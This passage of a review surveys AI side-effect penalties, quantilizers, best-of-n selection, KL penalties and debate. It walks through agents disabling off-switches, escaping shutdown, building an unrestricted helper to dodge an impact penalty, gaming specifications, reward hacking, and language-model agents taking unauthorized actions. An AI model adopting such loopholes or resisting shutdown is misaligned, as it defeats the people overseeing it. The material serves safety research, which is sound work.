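Suppose a person is about to eat some sushi. Once they have eaten it, every state that still contains the sushi is out of reach, and a penalty based on the starting state counts that loss whoever caused it. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by stopping the person from eating. The inaction baseline removes that incentive because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. It creates a different problem when the agent earns 50 points for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken. The agent is still penalized for the intact vase after it has collected the points, so it does better by putting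 the vase back where it will break. The stepwise baseline counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent on each combination of baseline and deviation measure 20 times, for 10,000 episodes. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. The failing combinations scored 0, so the safety measure caused the harm in both grids. The exception in the vase grid was when γ was 1 and the measure counted only losses. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off carried no penalty and there was none to undo.

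In a third grid, from Leike and colleagues, the agent did need a penalty to avoid a side effect. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it irreversibly into a corner. The agent with no penalty took that route and scored 0. So did every agent with the unreachability measure, because pushing the box in any direction makes the original arrangement unreachable. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1, since a box in a corner rules out far more states than a box beside a wall.

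Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids, with 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The agent could see a reward of 1 for finishing its task but not the penalty of 2 for causing the side effect. Their full method got the best outcome on all five grids, while an ordinary agent failed three. They then changed one design choice at a time. With the starting state as baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When they penalized only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off-switch.

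Penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve goals is counterintuitive, but it discourages the agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that is off cannot pursue any goal, so escaping an imminent shutdown raises its score on nearly all of them and incurs a large penalty if gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues remark that this makes an agent passive without requiring a correct model of what people want. Carey had found that requirement to be a weakness in the framework behind the off-switch game. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it had the same baseline and counted gains. The baseline and the counting of gains therefore deserve most of the credit, which is hard to see without separating the parts of the penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues did.

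Running the agents can also avoid mistakes people make when they predict the agents' behavior by reasoning alone. Daniel Filan once worked out on paper what relative reachability would do in a test case, and found while preparing to interview Krakovna for AXRP that his answer was completely wrong.

### SafeLife

The grids had dozens of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a much larger test, SafeLife, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy them. It might earn reward for building grey patterns in marked places, while its reward does not depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby.

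Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation there. SafeLife has billions of states, so the agent could not compute its abilities exactly and had to learn to estimate them. It first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm (PPO) on the task reward alone, the results were:

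| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value prevented more side effects than the attainable utility penalty in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

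This is better evidence than the grids could provide, and it supports the odd idea that an agent can avoid damage by protecting its ability to pursue a goal nobody cares about. The details carried over less well. In the small grid with the crate, the agent needed about five auxiliary rewards, and adding more reduced side effects. In SafeLife one was enough, and four or eight did worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They also suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards but is not part of the original argument. They tested the agents only on the levels used for training. Training itself was not safe, because the penalty affects only what an agent has learned to do.

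### Building a helper

The attainable utility penalty depends on what the agent itself can do. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent can exploit this in another gridworld. The agent earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for any robot reaching a red button, so the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get the red button pressed. If the agent is five steps from the red button and each step multiplies the value by 0.9, its ability to get the button pressed is worth 0.59. The parts of a second robot lie beside the agent.

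With the stepwise baseline, the agent can proceed like this:

1. It assembles the helper without legs. The quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so its ability stays at 0.59 and it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then pursue the agent's real goal without any restriction.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. If the agent were to set off for the red button now, the helper would be standing still and could not get in the way. The ability is still 0.59.
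4. From then on the agent does nothing. The penalty compares its action with doing nothing, so it is zero at every step, whatever the helper does.

The penalty could be repaired by looking further ahead, assuming that the agent will follow some fixed policy for the next few turns. The agent can get around this by programming the helper to protect the agent's access to the red button while the agent follows that policy, and to act freely once the agent does anything else. This trick fails if the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the agent really does nothing, and the helper cannot distinguish the real inaction from the assumed inaction. Armstrong argues that the penalty then behaves like one with the inaction baseline.

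The inaction baseline still restricts the helper, though less than it restricted the agent. An agent that walks past the red button is penalized for coming within reach of it. The helper can walk past without a penalty if the agent has no way of ordering it to press the button. For the helper, the restriction covers pressing the button, but not being able to press it. The agent can sometimes get the same benefit without a helper. If it prevents itself from turning while it walks, it can pass the red button without ever being able to reach it.

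Penalties for losing ability work better. If the agent gives its only legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for that. Armstrong therefore thinks the construction does more damage to attainable utility preservation, which was meant to keep an agent from gaining power, than to relative reachability, which was meant to keep options open.

A reader commented that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish helpers from people. Penalizing the agent whenever anybody becomes better at achieving an auxiliary goal would give it a reason to hold people back. The reader expected a robust measure to need specific knowledge of its environment. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments. But SafeLife can't settle this, because its trained agents were nowhere near able to build another agent out of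 cells.

### Delays, defaults and weights

If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase later breaks, a stepwise baseline gives no penalty for the break, because by then the baseline includes the vase on the belt. The off-switch grid of Turner and colleagues raised the same difficulty. Their agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so it could still do so after waiting one step, and the difference in its abilities between disabling the switch and waiting was tiny. They put the penalty for disabling the switch at 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would have made it 250 with their settings. A version of their method that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test.

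The usual remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing more, once with its latest action and once without. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe problems with this in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The simulation of a robot's jump can't include a proper landing, because it assumes that the robot does nothing after take-off. They also repeat an example from later work by Krakovna and others, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to close it.

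Closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action, just as putting the rescued vase back on the belt does. The inaction baseline encourages both, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna and others later proposed using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every moment its task remains done, so that it would not undo the result. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, that the rewards might be large enough to outweigh new side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown.

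All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better default, but the designer would have to specify a separate default for each kind of task.

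The weight can also be hard to choose. In the example with the shelf and the window, any λ from 0.33 to 10 worked, but Lindner and colleagues report a warning from Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. If the range is narrow, starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful is risky, because a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In the small grids of Turner and colleagues, the agent never reached its goal with a weight above 1. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

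Chaotic systems can leave no useful range of penalty weights. If moving about changes next month's weather, every action has an enormous impact, and a weight low enough to let the agent move may also be low enough to let it cause a hurricane. An agent that predicts better will notice more of these effects. Arbital's *Low impact* describes how an AI might behave well in training and then, after deployment, adopt a more accurate model of physics in which everything it could do affects every particle in its future. The penalty would no longer favour one action over another, and by then the AI might be too intelligent to shut down.

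### Why the grids did not show this

The five gridworlds of Turner and colleagues could not reveal the problem because their agents had no way to delegate, not because the grids were small. The agents could only move in four directions or do nothing, so a penalty on their abilities amounted to a penalty on everything they could bring about. SafeLife added billions of states without making delegation any more practical, so it could not reveal the problem either. Armstrong's world is a small gridworld, but it reveals the problem because its agent can assemble a robot, program it and talk to it.

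The modellers also made other choices when they built the grids. Each grid had a do-nothing action, which was either harmless or caused the harm being tested. The grids were predictable, so small actions had small effects. Each contained one side effect, which its designers had chosen in advance. Krakovna told AXRP that the sushi grid was meant to capture an idea of interference that she had in mind but had not yet managed to define. The grid did this well. A test built this way can show whether a measure avoids a failure that somebody has thought of. Krakovna and colleagues claimed no more than that, and called avoiding these failures a "bare minimum".

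Even then, an impact measure can pass a gridworld test for the wrong reason. The penalty for unreachability of the starting state passed the sushi test, although it should have led the agent to take the sushi. The agent can never return to the starting state in that grid, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on behaviour. In the interview, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld.

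### Measures without human values

Impact measures were initially appealing because they might work without any account of what people value. Rohin Shah argued that no such measure could also be useful, and Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agreed. The physical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Without information about which changes are disasters, a penalty strict enough to rule out every disaster will also rule out most of what people want an AI system to do. If the designer relaxes the penalty to allow useful work, it will also allow some changes that people would hate but that are physically no larger than the useful ones.

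Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system therefore chooses the reaction that produces the least waste for its output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would give off a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Making the penalty larger or smaller doesn't help, because that only changes how much each kilogram counts. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. In a smaller example from Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if there was something special about the water.

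One reply is that a measure can include some human values and still be worth having. Krakovna suggested putting them into the features the agent uses to describe the world, or into the weights on different options. She was not certain this would be easier than teaching an AI system what people want in general, but she thought a separate term for low impact might at least make the reward function easier to interpret.

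Turner and colleagues instead reply that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others. Broken equipment, for example, is bad for almost any plan that involves a factory. If that holds widely, random goals can stand in for the ones people care about, and an agent that protects the random goals will mostly protect the others too. Their success with a handful of random rewards is evidence for this. But the designer of a gridworld deliberately puts in almost everything a random reward could refer to, whereas a random reward over the physical world might mostly concern the positions of air molecules. The same difficulty may also arise in SafeLife. When Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary reward at random from a shrunken picture of the grid, without training a network to find its main features, their method reduced side effects only slightly on three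 of the four tasks. The reply also doesn't help with the chemical plant unless the auxiliary goals include some that poison would make harder to achieve.

Turner went on to study power directly, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) joins attainable utility preservation to the theorems on power-seeking.

### Language-model agents

Side effects are an ordinary problem for AI agents in 2026. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, in which an agent can do what the user asked but also take an unauthorized action, such as writing to the wrong person. Across 11 leading models, 15.2% of runs included such an action. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others, and it varied almost fivefold between models that were about equally good at finishing the task. The test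 checks each action against a record of what the user had authorized. A measure of distance from doing nothing could not replace that record, because an email to the wrong colleague changes the world about as much as an email to the right one.

Researchers have published few tests of impact measures on agents like these. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes the measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, mainly because they require observable states, while advanced agents can work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe. Computation is another obstacle, because exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and attainable utility needs an estimate of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal.

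Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid both obstacles by changing what the penalty measures. They keep the shape of attainable utility preservation but replace the agent's abilities with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default action. The weight λ changes as the agent works:

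new λ = λ + η × (harm − target)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and harm is a number from 0 to 1. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one action in ten is harmful. This neatly avoids having to guess the weight in advance.

They tried the method on text adventure games from a collection called MACHIAVELLI, which comes with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each watching for a different kind of problem, such as harm or dishonesty. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the averages were:

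| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a separate coding test, the method also kept the rate of bad outcomes near the chosen target.

The overseers might object to an agent building a helper, because they judge the action rather than the agent's abilities, but they would have to recognize what the helper was for. The measure can no longer claim to be free of human values, because both the overseers' instructions and the default action contain them. These games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the option that a language model had marked with the fewest violations as the default.

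Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to make it fail. The proof works because a large enough λ makes the agent take the default action every time. It assumes that the default action never does harm, which rules out letting go of the wheel as the default for an agent driving a car. It also assumes that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. Overman and Bayati add that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it limits the long-run rate of harm and raises λ only after some harm has occurred.

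## Quantilizers

An agent with an impact measure still searches for the action with the highest total score, and its designers rely on the penalty to keep harmful actions from scoring highest. If the penalty has a gap, a thorough search can find it, as Armstrong's agent does when it assembles a helper. A quantilizer instead limits how hard the agent searches.

Searching hard for the highest-scoring action works badly when the score is imperfect. Suppose the score is accurate for most actions but far too high for a few. The top-scoring action may then be very good, or its score may be very wrong, and the more actions the agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one of the errors. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving what its designer intended. Its first example is King Midas,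 who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases from machine learning. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

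### Choosing from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses a base distribution γ over actions, where γ(a) might be the probability that a person in the same position would take action a. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and counts down from the best until their base probabilities add up to q. A q-quantilizer takes each of these actions with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others. If an action straddles the boundary, it gets whatever probability is left. Taylor broke ties arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has a version that divides the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to γ.

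MIRI's example of a dangerous maximizer is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. With invented numbers and q = 0.1, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Score | Base probability | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from causing a crash | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Make a skilled trade | 20 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |
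| Buy a sound fund | 8 | 0.2 | 0.599 | 0 |
| Leave the money in the bank | 2 | 0.7599 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer scores about 13.8 on average, compared with 4.0 for the base distribution. It causes a crash ten times as often, but still only once in a thousand choices.

The guarantee generalizes that factor of ten. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q, so

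Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designers don't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it, because this bound holds for every non-negative harm function c.

A quantilizer also gets the highest average score of any agent that satisfies this constraint. The inequality has to hold for every c, including one that is 1 for a single action and 0 for all the others, so no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. The best strategy under these caps is to give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, working down the ranking until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Designers who knew more about the harm could do better. If they knew that crashes were the only danger, they could forbid crashes and maximize over the rest.

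The guarantee also covers building a helper, the strategy that defeated the impact measure. A quantilizer might build an unrestricted maximizer to do its work, but that action has a base probability like any other. If people in the agent's position would almost never do it, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

### A thousand choices

If the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance of disaster on each choice. Over a thousand choices, the chance of at least one disaster can reach 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in ten. An agent that makes a choice every minute reaches a thousand choices in about 17 hours.

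The designers could quantilize the whole sequence of a thousand choices as one action. The base distribution leads to disaster in about one such sequence in a thousand, and multiplying by 100 gives one in ten again. So quantilizing each choice separately doesn't make the worst case any worse, as long as each disaster comes from a single choice.

Quantilizing each choice separately differs from quantilizing the whole output when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose an agent writes a 20-word message and quantilizes each word with q = 0.5. Each word is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular message can be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A disastrous message that the base distribution produces once in ten million attempts might then appear once in ten. Quantilizing the whole message with q = 0.5 would at most double the chance of disaster.

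That stronger protection makes the agent much less useful. Suppose an agent makes a thousand choices, each scoring between 0 and 1, and the base distribution picks evenly from that range, for an average total of 500. An agent that quantilizes each choice with q = 0.01 scores about 995. An agent that picks a random sequence from the best 1% of sequences scores only about 524, because most totals over a thousand random choices fall close to 500. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

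### What the base distribution has to supply

The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution is safe, and designers have to know roughly how safe it is. Observing people is a slow way to find out. If 10,000 recorded actions include no disaster, the designers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could then still cause a disaster in up to 3% of its choices. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take about three million records without a disaster.

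Useful actions must also be much more common than disasters. If one base action in a thousand would solve the problem, q has to be about 0.001 for the agent to find a solution reliably, and a one-in-a-million disaster can then become a one-in-a-thousand disaster. If solutions are as rare as disasters, the guarantee no longer limits the chance of disaster. This seriously limits the use of quantilizers for work that people can't do themselves. A cure for a disease that nobody knows how to treat may be among the things people would almost never try, along with many dangerous ones.

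The assumption that c is never negative is easy to overlook. It means that the score may leave out harms but not benefits. Suppose 99% of the things people do have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 99. The base distribution then has no hidden cost on average. But if the score ranks the bad 1% highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always does something that costs 99. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to such cases:

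average true value ≥ average score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

Here k is the average hidden cost under the base distribution, and c now stands for the largest hidden benefit. In the example, k is 0, c is 1 and the loss is exactly 99. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have a limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the base distribution is the only strategy that has one. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the quantilizer has a guarantee, but the best one comes from either imitation or outright maximization.

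Taylor identified a related problem that arises when small, ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences that cancel out on average. The harms alone may then be so large that multiplying them by 100 gives a useless bound.

### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent saw a misleading score. For each game, one neural network learned to copy all the recordings of people playing, which made it an imitator. Another learned to copy only the recordings with the highest misleading scores, which made it an approximate quantilizer. A third agent maximized the misleading score by reinforcement learning.

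| Game | Score the agent saw | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

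The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

These results don't match the theory very well. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, since trapping the ball can only be a hidden cost, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. Carey points out that the theorem assumes access to the exact base distribution, whereas the networks had only samples of it and copied them imperfectly. Selection also leaves few samples, since the best 1% of the 380 Video Pinball recordings is about four games. A guarantee limits how badly an agent can do but doesn't predict that it will do well.

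### Taking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling turns any language model into something very close to a quantilizer. The model writes n answers to the same question, and a reward model, a second network trained to predict what people would prefer, picks the one it scores highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The expected cost is therefore at most n times that of a single sample, for any non-negative cost function. Best-of-100 has the same bound as a 0.01-quantilizer. The quantilizer scores slightly higher, as Taylor's optimality result requires. Its average choice is at the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100.

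The bound holds for a real network, even if the network doesn't maximize anything. Most of the models in earlier sections have to assume that it does. The bound still depends on an assumption about how often the base model does harm, and harm can add up over repeated use. If a harmful answer turns up once in a million samples, a service that answers a million questions with best-of-100 may give up to 100 harmful answers.

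Reward models make mistakes, so the real quality of answers may not keep improving as n grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. In one experiment, they had a small model write 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the reward model wrong only about the responses it scored highest. As n increased, the reward model's score kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. They found a similar pattern in some runs with reward models trained on noisy preference data, using a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. In other runs, selecting by the trained reward model's score lowered true quality from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

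Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the pattern, which is that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. This is too general. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.09 for n = 1, 0.71 for n = 25, 0.06 for n = 500 and 0.99 for n = 50,000, so it reverses twice. The theorem does hold if true reward has a single peak as the score rises, as in their first experiment.

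They recommend either using a sample of true rewards to choose n, or picking one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. When the reward model was wrong about the top 5% of responses, the second method yielded about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. It resembles quantilization in that it does not always take the top answer.

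*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) comes still closer to Taylor's construction. In earlier theoretical work, Audrey Huang and colleagues had found best-of-n suboptimal, though in practice a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method they proposed. Sriraman and Block think this gap between theory and practice is explained by the measure of success, which for Huang and colleagues was average true reward. If success is instead measured by how often an answer beats one from the base model, best-of-n with the right n is optimal, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. If n is too large, best-of-n still selects answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

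Their remedy regularizes best-of-n using the total amount by which answers' probabilities exceed M times their base probabilities. This total is zero exactly when no answer is more than M times as likely as in the base model, which is a quantilizer's cap with M = 1/q. They prove that the regularized version keeps the optimal performance and does not get worse as n grows. Drawing more samples then gives a better estimate of which answers belong in the top fraction, without narrowing that fraction.

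### A penalty on divergence

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often use a looser restraint. They reward the model for high scores and penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance between a new distribution P and a base distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its base probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy is found by multiplying each output's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains.

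A quantilizer caps the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for every x, whereas a KL penalty restrains only the average of that ratio's logarithm. The difference is large for rare disasters. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in ten thousand. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can raise it to about 38%. A KL limit still provides some protection, since an outcome that is impossible under the base model stays impossible.

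How much a KL penalty helps depends on how the reward model errs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true value plus an error. They prove that if scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large scores falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

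The policy occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose a score above t has a base probability of 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 5/t adds at least about 5 to the average score. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.07 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. If the huge scores come from errors, the policy is no more useful to people than the base model, because it behaves almost identically. Kwa and colleagues note that designers can prevent this by capping the reward, though a cap can introduce errors of its own. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

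Kwa and colleagues also examine an agent that picks at random among all outputs scoring above a threshold, which makes it a quantilizer. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to the base distribution's average. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but the agent has taken on extra risk for no benefit. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

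Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and mostly found light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. So the catastrophe in their theorem did not seem to apply to these reward models. Yet Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found in 2023 that optimizing against reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly but be noisy about mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers, even with light tails and errors that average out to zero.

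### When the base is an imitation

Taylor's base distribution might describe what a person would do, but in practice it has to be a network trained to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out behaviour the person would never choose. It therefore gives that behaviour a small probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because it multiplies the predictor's rate of disaster rather than the person's.

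Cohen and colleagues prove a result about an ideal predictor that gives weight to every computable hypothesis, and more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and maximise reward from then on. Past data can't count against this hypothesis. If it takes 30 more bits to write down than the ordinary hypothesis, it has about a billionth of the weight, and an agent that follows it diverges from the predictor by about 21 nats in total, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented events more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

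No real network is such a predictor, so the paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art language model. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned reward when another model judged the student's reply to be positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a total KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

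With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget at the start to establish the silence, and each further empty line used almost none. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. A language model judge preferred the unmodified Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (roughly e¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent had moved more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the imitation.

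Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower divergence per word, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. This is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated choices. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

One proposed alternative is a base that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, this base never overstates how likely the person is to do something. A quantilizer built on it would then again be at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any given action, except that it would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. But nobody knows how to compute such a base efficiently for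 a large network.

### Which predictions held

Taylor's model implies that an agent should select from the top of a trusted distribution without optimizing too hard, and the experiments mostly support this. Maximizers failed in all three of Carey's games, and Khalaf and colleagues often found the best answers at a moderate n. Taylor's model does not give the best n or q, which depends on where the reward model's errors lie. Khalaf and colleagues needed a sample of true rewards to find it.

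The cap on how much likelier any output can become has also held up well, since it reappeared in the 2026 work on best-of-n for reasons unrelated to disasters. The trusted base distribution has not held up as well, because the model takes it as given, while Carey had too few recordings to approximate it well and the Mixtral agent found behaviour in its base that real teachers would hardly ever show. These experiments also measured ordinary losses of quality, which are common enough to count, whereas the guarantee was meant for harms too rare to appear in any test of that size.

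## Debate between AI systems

Debate aims to produce a better score for work that people can't judge unaided, whereas a quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimizes a flawed score. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards a system only for winning.

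In an example from Irving and his co-authors, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each debater gains by raising whatever counts against the other's answer. Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical claim and supported with a small experiment and a theorem about an idealized debate.

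### One path through the tree

The theorem comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems into classes. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

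Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play leads to the right answer, in a debate of polynomially many statements. They used the known fact that one can put any yes-or-no question in PSPACE into the form

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

where H is a calculation that takes polynomial time. Alice, who argues for yes, chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the others. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob does. If it is no, Bob has one to anything Alice does. The judge calculates H once, for the values they chose, and can ignore all the other debates they might have had.

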